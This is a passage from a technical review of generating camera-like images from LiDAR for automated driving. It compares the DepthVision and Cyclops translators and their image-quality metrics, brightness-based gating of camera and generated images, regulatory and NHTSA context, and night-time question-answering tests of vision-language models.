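where ρ is the surface's reflectance, α the angle at which the beam strikes it (zero is head-on) and R the distance. A white wall at 20 metres therefore returns a quarter as much light as the same wall at 10. Part of the network estimates a correction for each pixel, so that one material keeps roughly the same brightness across the image.

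Learned densification clearly beat a hand-designed filling method, with a PSNR of 27.2 decibels against 22.4. It took 52 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, while the hand-designed method took 10.6 on an ordinary processor. The improvement seems worth the extra time. However, the hand-designed method was not DepthVision's, and nobody has compared the learned method with DepthVision's densification on the same data.

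It is also unclear how well the learned method would work on a road. Five scans at ten per second span 0.4 seconds. The Cyclops robot travelled at 0.5 to 1.5 metres per second, so it moved at most 60 centimetres in that time, while a car at 50 km/h moves 5.6 metres. Moving traffic is a bigger concern. To prevent smears, the methods in both papers filter out moving objects before merging the scans, and Gao, Shu and colleagues also chose training sequences with few such objects. This helps produce clean pictures of buildings and lawns, but on a road the same filter could delete a pedestrian who is crossing. A car would need a filter that removes only a moving object's outdated points and keeps its newest ones.

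Most cars with LiDAR don't carry the Livox sensor. Gao, Shu and colleagues adapt data from other LiDAR sensors by matching the Livox's field of view, point density and intensity range before densification. They show plausible example images from several sensors but report no scores.

### DepthVision's generator

A densified LiDAR image has one value per pixel, compared with three in a colour photograph. Many photographs can fit the same measurements. For example, a red car and a blue car of the same shape return the same distances. If training only minimises the average error per pixel, the network does best by producing a compromise between the possible photographs, which makes the image blurred and the car a murky mix of red and blue.

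A generative adversarial network (GAN) counters blur by training two networks against each other. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real photographs from generated images, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. A blurred car is easy to identify as generated, so the generator is penalized for blur. In a conditional GAN, the discriminator also receives the LiDAR image, so it should also reject a realistic street that doesn't match the LiDAR data.

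DepthVision's GAN follows pix2pix, a widely used design for turning one kind of image into another. Its generator is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages to capture the overall layout and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry fine detail from each shrinking stage directly to the matching enlarging stage, so the outline of a car in the LiDAR image can reappear in the same place in the output.

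The discriminator scores each 70-by-70-pixel patch separately. At the focal length used above, a patch is about as wide as a car 22 metres away. That is large enough to show a smudged wheel or a broken lane line, but this kind of discriminator does little to check whether the whole scene makes sense.

For LiDAR input x and real photograph y, the generator G and discriminator D give a generator loss of roughly

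$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\log D\big(x, G(x)\big) + 100\,\lVert y - G(x)\rVert_1$$

The first part is the adversarial loss, which is small when the discriminator classifies the generated image as real. The second is the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between generated and real pixels. With pixel values from −1 to 1, an average error of 0.1 adds 10 to the total, while the adversarial loss adds only about 0.7 when the discriminator can only guess. The L1 loss therefore dominates, at least in size. Its heavy weight should make the generator less likely to produce an attractive scene that has little to do with the road, but it also brings back some of the blur.

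DepthVision then uses a second, much smaller network, the refiner, to sharpen edges and suppress artefacts in the image. The refiner estimates a correction from the current image and the LiDAR projection, then adds it to the image. It repeats this three times. DepthVision trains the refiner and the generator jointly.

Kirchner and colleagues trained one version of the generator on 5,744 samples from the driving simulator CARLA and another on nuScenes, removing all photographs with an average brightness below 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 from both datasets. LiDAR measurements of a street are much the same at noon and at midnight, so they contain almost no information about the time of day. Because the generator learned only from bright photographs, it produces a daytime image even from a midnight scan. That image lacks anything that matters only after dark, such as whether a distant pair of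 headlamps is lit. A gate then sets how much of the generated image to use, based on the brightness of the real photograph.

Kirchner and colleagues evaluated the images by their effect on other models and did not report standard image-quality scores. That priority is sensible because the images are meant to be useful to a VLM, but the lack of standard scores makes DepthVision's translator hard to compare with others.

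### Earlier translators

LiDAR-to-image translation predates its use with VLMs. In *Semantics-aware Multi-modal Domain Translation*, Cortinhal, Kurnaz and Aksoy (2021) used semantic labels as an intermediate step. One network labelled the LiDAR points with classes such as road, car and person, and a conditional GAN converted these into a label map for the corresponding camera view. Another network then generated an image from that map. The labels help keep a car recognisable, but the final network supplies all of its colour and detail. In *Depth- and Semantics-aware Multi-modal Domain Translation*, Cortinhal and Aksoy (2023) added depth and suggested using the method as a fail-safe for automated vehicles.

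In *LiGenCam*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a GAN much like DepthVision's and tested which LiDAR data it needs. Their 128-beam sensor provided images of range (distance), reflectance and ambient near-infrared light. The generated photographs had a PSNR of 8.3 decibels with range alone and 19.4 with all three inputs. The researchers then added a training loss that compares how a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as road, car or another class, responds to the generated and real images. This reduced LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference, from 0.37 to 0.31.

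The range-only score of 8.3 decibels is suspiciously low. A plain grey rectangle would typically score around 12 against a street photograph, so that version probably had a training problem as well as too little information. The result is therefore weaker evidence against DepthVision, which also works from distance alone, than it first appears. The advantage of combining inputs is more believable, though it might shrink at night, because the ambient channel records light already present in the scene, which by day is mostly sunlight.

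The LiGenCam scores may also be inflated. The vehicle drove the same route repeatedly, and the researchers picked test frames at random, discarding only the five frames before and after each. The network could have trained on images of the same streets from another day. Cyclops avoids this by taking its training and test images from different places.

GANs are fast, and LiGenCam's generator takes only about 11 milliseconds per image. But it processes each frame separately, so colours and textures can flicker between frames.

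Diffusion models have largely overtaken GANs in image quality. They start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by the LiDAR data, and each step requires a pass through a large network. In *Enhancing Sensor Robustness in Automotive Systems*, Bounoua, Beaugeant and colleagues used 50 steps to reconstruct daytime nuScenes images from darkened copies combined with LiDAR and radar data, and they name the resulting delay as a limitation.

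The extra sensors made little difference in their test. The model reached 26.6 decibels from the darkened photograph alone, 26.8 with LiDAR added, and 27.0 with both LiDAR and radar. This is probably because they darkened the photographs digitally, which leaves most of the detail recoverable. Much less detail is recoverable when a camera fails or the road is unlit, so LiDAR should help more in those cases.

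### How Cyclops adds colour

Cyclops replaces the GAN with a bridge model, which is related to diffusion but starts from the LiDAR image instead of from noise. The LiDAR image and the missing photograph show the same scene, with kerbs and walls in the same places, so the model mainly has to change the appearance. Gao, Shu and colleagues reason that the model needs only a few steps because it starts so close to the target image.

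Cyclops uses the method from *LBM*, short for latent bridge matching, by Chadebec, Tasar and colleagues (2025). A latent is an image compressed into a smaller grid of numbers, from which a decoder can restore the picture. Working on latents saves a great deal of computation. Cyclops takes its encoder and decoder from the image generator SDXL and keeps them frozen.

During training, each example consists of the latent of a densified LiDAR image, $z_{\text{L}}$, and the latent of the matching photograph, $z_{\text{P}}$. The software creates a mixture of the two:

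$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_{\text{L}} + \tau\,z_{\text{P}} + \sigma\sqrt{\tau(1-\tau)}\;\epsilon$$

Here τ runs from 0 (all LiDAR) to 1 (all photograph), ε is random noise and σ sets its strength. The noise vanishes at both ends, which makes the route a "bridge" between two fixed points. A network receives the mixture and learns to predict the velocity

$$v = \frac{z_{\text{P}} - z_\tau}{1-\tau}$$

which is the distance still to go divided by the time left.

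To generate an image, Cyclops starts at the LiDAR latent and takes four steps. At each step it predicts a velocity and moves by a quarter of it. Suppose one number in the latent is 2 for the LiDAR image and should be 10 for the photograph. With perfect predictions, the velocity is always 8, and the number goes from 2 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. Real predictions are imperfect because the network doesn't have the photograph, but later steps can correct earlier errors.

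The number four comes from the training. Chadebec and colleagues found it best to train only on the few values of τ that the model will later use. They chose four equally spaced values, so the model can take at most four steps. One step was often enough for their own tasks. When removing objects from photographs, for example, their model with one step beat several diffusion methods with 50 steps on most measures. Turning LiDAR intensity into colour seems harder. When Gao, Shu and colleagues reduced Cyclops to two steps or one, the colours became less accurate and the textures softer.

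To limit flicker, Cyclops also gives the network the latent of the previous generated frame. An attention mechanism can pick up the colour of a wall from this latent even if the wall has since moved within the picture. The current LiDAR image enters through a separate attention step, so the shapes come from the new measurements and the previous frame supplies mainly colour. A mistake in one frame could carry over into the next. Early in training, the network received the real previous photograph, but later it increasingly received its own previous output, up to 80 per cent of the time, and so learned to cope with its own errors.

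The last addition is a "reward", a score for the finished latent that training tries to increase:

$$R = -\lVert \hat z_t - z_t\rVert_2^2 \;-\; 0.5\,\big\lVert (\hat z_t - \hat z_{t-1}) - (z_t - z_{t-1})\big\rVert_1$$

Here t is the frame number, z is the latent of the real photograph, and $\hat z$ is the latent of the generated one. The first term measures fidelity, and the second measures stability by comparing the change between generated frames with the change between real ones. Penalising every change would have been simpler, but it would have favoured a video with no motion. Software can calculate directly how each of the four steps affects the reward and adjust the network accordingly, so Cyclops doesn't need to try out actions and observe the score, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

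If $e_t = \hat z_t - z_t$ is the error in each frame, the stability term is $-0.5\,\lVert e_t - e_{t-1}\rVert_1$, which is highest when the error stays the same between frames. A van that is consistently the wrong colour is therefore penalised only by the fidelity term. This suits a video meant to look steady, but steadiness is not evidence that the colour is right. Neither term gives a pedestrian more weight than an equally large patch of hedge, so the "reward" does not specifically favour images that help a car to drive.

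Like DepthVision, Cyclops was trained only on bright scenes. Its dataset has 28,495 pairs of LiDAR and camera images, and the roughly 3,500 pairs taken in poor light or near darkness were all reserved for testing. The images are small, at 455 by 256 pixels, but close in size to the 448 by 280 image in the Alpamayo-R1 example.

### What the image scores measure

Gao, Shu and colleagues compared Cyclops with several other translators on the same densified images. They also tested Cyclops with one component removed at a time. Higher is better for PSNR, and lower is better for the other metrics.

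| Translator | FID | PSNR (dB) | Mean frame difference | Flicker variance | Seconds per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN (GAN) | 138.5 | 14.3 | 38.6 | 22.4 | 0.028 |
| Pix2Pix (GAN) | 102.3 | 16.3 | 31.8 | 17.6 | 0.022 |
| LDM (diffusion) | 74.2 | 19.6 | 33.3 | 18.9 | 3.28 |
| BBDM (bridge, many steps) | 68.5 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 14.6 | 2.75 |
| Cyclops | 43.5 | 22.5 | 14.3 | 7.1 | 0.238 |
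| Cyclops without densification | 185.6 | 11.2 | 46.7 | 30.2 | 0.235 |
| Cyclops without reward | 53.8 | 21.9 | 15.4 | 7.9 | 0.212 |
| Cyclops without previous frame | 48.6 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 12.5 | 0.193 |

Densification matters most by far. Without it, Cyclops did worse than the weakest GAN on every quality measure, which suggests that a better translator can't make up for sparse input. DepthVision's much cruder densification may therefore limit its image quality too, although DepthVision does fill in the gaps between points, which Cyclops without densification did not.

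Judging by their names, the two flicker measures capture how much the picture changes from frame to frame and how much that change varies. Steadiness comes mainly from the memory of the previous frame. Removing that memory raised the mean frame difference by 59 per cent and the flicker variance by 75 per cent, but hardly affected the quality of individual images. Removing the reward raised FID by about ten points but barely changed the flicker measures, even though half of the reward formula is about stability. The frame difference would be easier to interpret with a figure for the real camera video, since a moving robot's view has to change and the ideal value is therefore not zero.

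The Pix2Pix row is the closest available stand-in for DepthVision's generator, which uses the same basic design. It is only a rough guide, because DepthVision adds the refiner, uses depth instead of intensity and was trained on about 28,000 samples of real road scenes. The comparison also favored Cyclops, because it used the robot, sensor and scenery for which Cyclops's developers had tuned it.

FID stands for Fréchet inception distance. To compute it, an evaluator runs a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through an image-recognition network and records the network's internal features. For each set, the evaluator calculates the average μ of these features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together:

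$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The subscripts stand for real and generated images. FID is zero if the two sets have the same statistics. Blur, odd textures and unnatural colours raise it.

FID compares whole collections of images, so shuffling the generated images among the scenes would not change the score. A translator could therefore get a good FID by generating lifelike streets that omit the car ahead. For this reason, Xu and colleagues preferred paired measures for *LiGenCam*. FID also depends on which images are used and how many, so comparing Cyclops's 43.5 with a score from another dataset is of little use.

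Unlike FID, PSNR compares each generated image with its matching photograph, and Cyclops also leads on PSNR, which makes its FID more convincing. But PSNR averages over all pixels. In an image like DepthVision's, a pedestrian 50 metres away would be about 29 pixels tall and 9 wide, or 0.1% of the picture. Erasing that person would hardly change the PSNR, while a slightly wrong shade of grey across the road would lower it noticeably. For driving, a more useful measure would count how many of the pedestrians and vehicles in the real photograph a detector can still find in the generated image, and how many it finds that aren't in the photograph.

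Paired scores also require a clear photograph to compare with, and none exists for an unlit road. A faithful daytime rendering would score badly against the camera's nearly black image, so night-time output has to be tested indirectly. In one such test, an unmodified segmentation network did much better in near darkness with Cyclops images than with camera images.

### How old the picture is

The Cyclops translator takes 0.238 seconds per frame, and densification adds 0.043 to 0.055 seconds. The driving model can only start processing the picture after both steps, which take about 0.29 seconds in total. In that time, a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres, close to its own length. This delay may not matter much when following another car at a steady distance, but it could matter if someone steps into the road.

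Pix2Pix with the same densification would take about 0.07 seconds, in which the car would travel about 1 metre. The car would travel another 3 metres while waiting for Cyclops's better images. The diffusion model LDM would need more than 3 seconds per frame, in which the car would travel 46 metres. Cyclops is a reasonable compromise for a robot at walking pace. In a car, whether its extra quality is worth the delay depends on how much it helps the driving model, which FID doesn't measure.

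The delay also grows with the number of cameras. A LiDAR with an all-round view could in principle replace all six cameras on a nuScenes car, but running the Cyclops translator for one view after another would take 1.4 seconds, during which the car would travel 20 metres at the same speed. Processing the views in parallel would avoid this, but would require more computing hardware in a vehicle that already has to run a driving model. Software could offset part of the delay by projecting the LiDAR points to where the camera will be 0.3 seconds later, because the car's own motion over such a short time is easy to predict. Other road users are less predictable, and they would still appear where they were when the LiDAR measured them.

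## Deciding when the generated image should replace the camera

A generated image can improve on a black frame but degrade a clear photograph, so a system needs a gate that sets how much of the generated image to use. DepthVision's gate uses only brightness, so it is easy to understand and needs little computation. Brightness works for the dark, clear nights the gate was designed for, but it is a poor guide to most other camera faults.

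### How the brightness gate works

Kirchner and colleagues call the gate Luminance-Aware Modality Adaptation. It first turns each camera pixel into a single brightness value between 0 and 1:

$$I = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B$$

R, G and B are the pixel's red, green and blue values, also from 0 to 1. The weights come from a television standard, and green has the largest weight because human eyes are most sensitive to it.

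The whole-image version averages I over the frame to get a mean brightness L. If L is 0.15 or lower, the VLM receives only the generated image. If L is 0.35 or higher, it receives only the camera image. Between those thresholds the gate blends the two:

$$\alpha = \frac{L - 0.15}{0.35 - 0.15}, \qquad \text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{camera} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{generated}$$

A mean brightness of 0.20 gives α = 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so every pixel in the output is 25 per cent camera and 75 per cent generated. A patch of road whose brightness is 0.10 in the camera image and 0.50 in the generated one has a brightness of 0.40 in the output.

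The blending range is narrow, so a street lamp that raises the mean brightness from 0.20 to 0.25 doubles the camera's share from 25 to 50 per cent. The share falls again once the car passes the lamp, because the formula uses only the current frame. A driving model that uses several recent frames could therefore receive a different mixture in each.

The per-pixel version applies the same formula to each pixel, with α limited to between 0 and 1. This helps when a scene is partly lit. Suppose shop fronts with a brightness of 0.9 fill 30 per cent of the frame and an unlit road at 0.05 fills the rest. The mean is 0.305, so the whole-image gate uses 78 per cent camera everywhere, even on the road, where the camera recorded almost nothing. The per-pixel gate keeps the camera image for the shop fronts and replaces it on the road. However, the whole-image version did better in most tests with VLMs,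 possibly because frozen VLMs were not trained on images that combine camera and generated regions.

### Faults that leave the image bright

Kirchner and colleagues propose the design for darkness, glare, overexposure, motion blur and partial sensor failure, but they tested it only on day and night scenes. The outcomes below are therefore inferred from the formula rather than from experiments.

| Fault or scene | Whole-image gate | Per-pixel gate |
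|---|---|---|
| Black frame from a dead camera | Uses the generated image | Uses the generated image |
| Low sun that whitens the frame | Keeps the camera image | Keeps the camera image |
| Daytime fog | Keeps the camera image | Keeps nearly all of it |
| Frozen daylight frame | Keeps the old image | Keeps all but its dark areas |
| Dark mud on a fifth of a sunny frame | Keeps the camera image | Replaces the muddy area |
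| Black car in daylight | Keeps the camera image | Replaces much of the car |

Glare is the gate's most damaging miss. LiDAR can often still measure the road when glare from the sun washes out the camera image, so a useful substitute may exist, but the gate discards it because the camera frame is bright. The gate also misses motion blur, which spreads light between neighbouring pixels and hardly changes the average brightness.

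The right choice is less clear in fog. If a light-grey haze with a brightness of 0.8 and an opacity of 60 per cent covers a scene with an average brightness of 0.30, the new average is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.60, so the gate keeps the camera image. That may be the better choice, because fog weakens LiDAR as well, but brightness does not indicate which sensor has lost more.

The gate can also reject good camera data. If the black car's paint has a brightness of 0.08, the per-pixel gate replaces those pixels entirely, even though the camera recorded them well. Dark, absorbent paint also reflects laser pulses poorly, so the replacement pixels may come from the part of the generated image based on the least LiDAR data.

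The colour weights create a similar problem. A pure red pixel has a brightness of only 0.21, which makes the output 69 per cent generated. A pure blue pixel, at 0.07, is replaced entirely. The LiDAR cannot supply the missing colour of a traffic light or a police car's flashing light. Real lamps are rarely pure red or blue, and a camera often records their centres as nearly white, but the coloured glow around the centre distinguishes a red light from a green one.

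Two simple checks would catch some of these faults. Counting nearly white pixels would flag a dazzled camera, though a snowy road or a white lorry close ahead could also trigger this check. Comparing successive frames would catch many freezes, because random noise makes a live camera very unlikely to produce two identical images.

### When a bad camera is worse than none

Tests on conventional vision models (no language models) show that a system that combines sensors can be unsafe without a gate, even though it still has the good sensor's data. *UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) compared four networks that assign every LiDAR point to a class, such as car or road, and to a particular object. The networks were scored on panoptic quality, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well a network finds objects and how accurately it outlines them.

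The researchers trained two versions of each of four networks, one using only LiDAR and one also using cameras. They included missing camera images in the training of every camera version to prepare it for a missing camera. After training, they removed the cameras.

| Network | LiDAR only | LiDAR and cameras | Cameras removed | Change from LiDAR only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 | −5.0 |
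| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 | −4.2 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 | −4.6 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 | −1.2 |

The three older networks gained 3.1 to 6.4 points from working cameras. Because they had learned to depend on the images, they scored 4.2 to 5.0 points lower without working cameras than versions that had never used a camera, even though the LiDAR data was just as good.

A test on real night scenes showed the same pattern. After training on 630 daytime scenes, all three older networks scored lower with dark camera images than their LiDAR-only versions, by 2.1 to 3.1 points, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points higher. The test had only 15 night scenes, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. In a summary of related research in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, Mohan (2026) reports that leading networks lose 5 to 16 points from sensor failure and misalignment.

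For a car without cameras, the LiDAR-only version of IAL scores 77.0, compared with 73.7 for UP-Fuse, the best of the versions that use cameras. IAL's LiDAR-only version also scores higher at night, at 65.6 to 64.3. If a gate can establish that the cameras are useless, switching to a separate model that never relied on them may work better than even a careful mixture, though the car would have to carry a second model.

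A frozen VLM has no LiDAR-only version to switch to, so the nearest equivalent is to give it the generated image alone. DepthVision's blending range may therefore be too narrow, because giving a corrupted camera image even a quarter of the weight might do more harm than leaving it out. The published results compare blended input with camera-only input, so they do not test this.

### Learning how reliable the camera is

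UP-Fuse loses less because it estimates how reliable the camera data is at each location. During training, the software makes a damaged copy of a photograph by changing its brightness or contrast, matching its colours to another dataset, or simulating a lost camera. The same frozen image encoder then describes each location in both versions with a list of numbers, called features, and the software measures the distance d between the two lists. A large d means the damage has badly distorted the features at that location.

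A car on the road has no clean copy to compare with, so a small network learns to predict d from the damaged image alone. UP-Fuse converts the prediction into an uncertainty

$$U = 1 - e^{-d}$$

and multiplies the camera features by 1 − U before adding them to the LiDAR features. With d = 0.1, about 90 per cent of the camera's contribution remains. With d = 1 the share falls to 37 per cent, and with d = 3 to 5 per cent.

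The distance d is a better basis for a gate than brightness, because it measures how much the damage affects the network that uses the image. Glare should produce a large d even though the frame is bright, whereas black paint in sunshine shouldn't. Predicted and measured distances correlated most strongly for a lost camera (0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and less strongly for fog (0.73), brightness shifts (0.69) and colour changes (0.64).

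The estimate also helped when the cameras worked. Training on damaged images without it lowered the score on normal data from 79.6 to 78.9, apparently because the network came to rely too little on images, even undamaged ones. Adding the estimate raised the score to 80.7.

The uncertainty estimate would probably miss a frozen frame, because an old image can still be clean and have normal-looking features. It is harder to judge how much the estimate helps with misalignment. When Mohan and colleagues rotated the assumed camera position by 5 degrees, UP-Fuse lost 4.4 points and IAL lost 8.3. They credit the uncertainty estimate for the smaller loss, but the small network that produces it receives only camera features and cannot compare them directly with the LiDAR. A separate attention step, which selects the camera features relevant to each LiDAR location, may explain some of the difference.

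UP-Fuse adjusts features inside a network trained for that purpose, so engineers cannot simply attach it to a frozen VLM. They could, however, reuse its training method without changing the VLM. The small network would learn how far damage shifts the output of the VLM's own vision encoder, and 1 − U would replace α as the camera's share in each patch. This is still a proposal, and it could bring back the patchwork problem of DepthVision's per-pixel gate.

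### Comparing sensors and checking the translator

Software can detect a sharp but outdated image only by comparing it with something else, most obviously the LiDAR data. Suppose the camera freezes when a parked car is 30 metres ahead and the driver is travelling at 50 km/h. A second later, the parked car is 16 metres away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide should now span about 112 pixels, but in the frozen image it still spans 60. Software that projects the LiDAR points into the image would find points from the parked car far outside its outline.

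The comparison works only if something in the scene should have moved. A vehicle ahead travelling at the same speed stays the same size in the image, so the software would also have to check the roadside. Disagreement between the camera and the LiDAR also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A pedestrian who appears in the camera image but not in the LiDAR data could be a figure on a poster, or a real person too far away for the sparse beams to detect. In thick fog, both sensors may miss the same car and so agree while both are wrong. Disagreement should therefore make the system more cautious, but it is weak grounds for replacing the camera image with a generated one.

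The gate should also account for the quality of the generated image, which DepthVision's formula ignores. A dark camera image may still be better than an image generated from only a few points. One could estimate the quality by running the translator several times with different random noise and measuring how much each pixel varies. A wall that comes out grey every time deserves more trust than a car that alternates between red and blue. But a translator can also make the same mistake every time, particularly with objects that were rare in its training data, so low variation doesn't guarantee that the image is accurate.

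Another measure takes almost no extra computation, because DepthVision's densification already finds the nearest pixel with a real LiDAR measurement when it fills an empty one. The distance between the two pixels shows how far the depth value has been extended, and the gate could reduce the generated image's share where that distance is large. Neither measure has been tested as a gate for a driving VLM, so the case for them rests on how translators work.

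### Slowing down or stopping

When neither the camera image nor the generated one is good enough, the gate can signal the car to slow down, prompt the driver to take over, or make a minimal-risk stop, which is a controlled stop an automated car makes when it cannot continue safely and nobody takes control.

Slowing down makes driving much safer and adds only a modest delay. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 9 metres from 30 km/h, not counting reaction time. A lower speed can therefore make up for a shorter view ahead. It also reduces the distance the car covers while a slow translator produces an image.

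UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping on motorways, requires the system to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and compensate for them, for instance by reducing speed, refusing to switch on or handing control back to the driver. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal-risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request, though a severe failure can justify starting at once. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, and should not brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles also require a minimal-risk manoeuvre when the vehicle reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

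A generated image may be most useful in the ten seconds before the stopping manoeuvre begins. At 50 km/h the car covers 139 metres in that time, and it has to stay in its lane and avoid other traffic. An image that isn't good enough for the rest of the journey might still help the car reach a safe stopping place, but the manufacturer would have to show that it is reliable enough for that.

Stopping is not always safe either. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes involving Teslas stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the crashes cannot be attributed to poor visibility, but they show why a gate that stops the car at every doubtful frame would be dangerous.

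### The US inquiry into Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's Full Self-Driving system handles poor visibility. Despite its name, the system requires driver supervision. It relies entirely on cameras, so it has no LiDAR data from which to generate a substitute image. But it must still recognise when its camera images have become unreliable, which is also the first task of any gate that switches to generated images.

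Tesla introduced software to detect reduced camera visibility in 2021, when it began phasing out radar. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or fog, or warned the driver only immediately before a crash. NHTSA identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

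In March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, its more detailed stage of investigation. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and focuses on whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts drivers in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 requests. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction to its view, alert the driver and disengage, and why a 2024 update changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks how often the system's visibility checks miss real problems or raise false alarms, and what Tesla gave up when it tried to reduce unnecessary braking. Any gate must trade missed problems against false alarms, because a more sensitive one catches more bad images but also rejects more good ones.

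In its letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility to cover conditions that the car cannot correct, such as fog or a dazzling light, and notes that headlights may deal with ordinary darkness. The regulator is therefore most concerned with the bright, washed-out images that a brightness gate would accept. NHTSA relies on its general power to investigate safety defects and cites no technical standard for detecting degraded images.

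Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for the request about false alarms and unnecessary braking to 23 September. The inquiry still appears to be open in early December, with no recall announced.

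## Night-driving tests of generated images with language models

DepthVision appears to be the only system whose LiDAR-generated images have been tested with VLMs on real roads at night. With these images, the accuracy of two VLMs on safety-critical questions rose by 13.4 and 15.5 percentage points. But the gain probably amounts to six or seven questions per model, and both VLMs became slightly worse at recognising objects.

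### The questions and the inputs

Kirchner and colleagues wrote 400 questions by hand about daytime and nighttime front-camera images from the nuScenes validation set. They based the correct answers on human annotations and the dataset's 3D boxes, which mark each object's position and size. Every question refers to a single image, so none tests whether a model can follow movement.

There are three types of question. Safety-critical questions ask how many objects pose a danger, such as vehicles close enough to hit. Counting questions ask for the number of cars, pedestrians or other objects of one class. Object classification questions ask the model to name a particular object, often identified by its position relative to something else.

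The two VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, were frozen. The researchers ran them inside software based on the OpenEMMA planner but scored only their answers, not planned paths.

Each model answered the questions from the camera image alone, from the whole-image gate's output, and from the per-pixel gate's output. The charts in the paper's first version, which Kirchner and colleagues posted in September 2025, separate night from day at a mean brightness of 0.25. At that brightness, the camera image still makes up 50 per cent of the whole-image gate's output. Some night inputs may therefore have been blends of camera and generated images, and the scores measure the gate and the translator together.

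### Results at night

The table gives the share of correct answers at night, in per cent. The last column is the plain average of the other three.

| Model and input | Safety-critical | Counting | Object classification | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, camera only | 53.3 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2-VL, whole-image gate | 66.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2-VL, per-pixel gate | 44.4 | 85.5 | 80.7 | 70.2 |
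| LLaVA-1.6, camera only | 57.8 | 78.3 | 57.7 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6, whole-image gate | 73.3 | 83.9 | 53.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6, per-pixel gate | 60.0 | 79.4 | 61.6 | 67.0 |

With the whole-image gate, the overall improvement comes mostly from the safety-critical questions. Qwen's gain on those added 4.5 points to its average, and its losses on the other two types subtracted 1.8. LLaVA improved on counting as well as safety, but lost 3.9 points on classification. This pattern makes sense for images generated from LiDAR, because the sensor measures a nearby vehicle's position and rough shape, which is most of the information needed to answer a safety question. The translator has to invent the colour and texture that help distinguish types of object.

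Kirchner and colleagues write that counting and classification also became more robust, particularly at night. With the whole-image gate, only LLaVA's counting score supports this. Classification improved with the per-pixel gate, perhaps because that gate keeps the camera's view of anything under a street lamp.

On safety, Qwen scored 54.8 per cent by day and 53.3 at night with the camera alone, so darkness had hardly hurt it. The generated images raised its night score to 66.7, well above its daytime score. The day and night scenes are different, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gain is hard to explain as recovery of information lost to darkness. The generated images may make nearby cars stand out more than photographs do. They may also simply make Qwen report hazards more often, which would raise the score if most of the scenes contain one. Separate figures for missed hazards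 and false alarms would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports only the combined score.

LLaVA's results better support the use of generated images at night. Its safety score fell from 83.0 per cent by day to 57.8 per cent at night, and the generated images recovered 15.5 of the 25.2 points lost.

### How many answers changed

The paper doesn't report how many of the 400 questions were safety-critical questions about night scenes, but the percentages give a strong hint. All six night safety scores in the table correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 45:

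| Input | Qwen2-VL | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 24 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Whole-image gate | 30 of 45 | 33 of 45 |
| Per-pixel gate | 20 of 45 | 27 of 45 |

If the test had fewer than 350 questions, the number must be a multiple of 45 to produce all six rounded scores. With 45 questions, the headline gains would be six more correct answers for Qwen and seven for LLaVA, and with 90 they would be twelve and fourteen.

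The first version of the paper makes 45 safety questions more likely than 90. It describes the test set as 100 images, half taken by day and half at night, while the later version describes it as 400 questions. All scores are the same in both versions, so they probably describe the same test, with about four questions per image. Fifty night images could easily supply 45 safety questions, but 90 would require nearly two per image.

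Some of the other scores don't fit a single count of right answers in a fixed set of questions. By day, LLaVA scored 83.0 per cent on safety with the camera and 82.9 with the per-pixel gate. Even in a set of 400 questions, one answer is worth 0.25 points, so scoring the same set once can't produce a gap of 0.1. Qwen's three night counting scores don't fit any single set of up to 220 questions either. The researchers may have left out answers they couldn't interpret, which would change the total from one row to the next, or they may have averaged several runs. The figure of 45 is therefore a fairly good inference from one column of the results.

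Whether six answers could be luck depends on how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose the generated images corrected six of Qwen's answers and spoiled none. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a result at least that lopsided would occur with probability

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 \approx 0.03$$

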